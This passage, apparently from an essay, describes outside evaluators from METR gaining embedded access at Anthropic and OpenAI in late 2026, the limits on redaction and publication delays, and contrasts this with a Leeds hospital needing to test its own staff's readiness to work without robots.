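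Outside assessors have begun to work inside the AI companies without waiting for new laws. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from the evaluation group METR access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* explains that the company can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI made agreements with four organisations, including METR. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* allows the company to remove confidential information and ask for delays in publication. These assessors can examine a model much more closely than a hospital could, but the hospital in Leeds has to test for itself whether its night staff could turn every patient without the robots.
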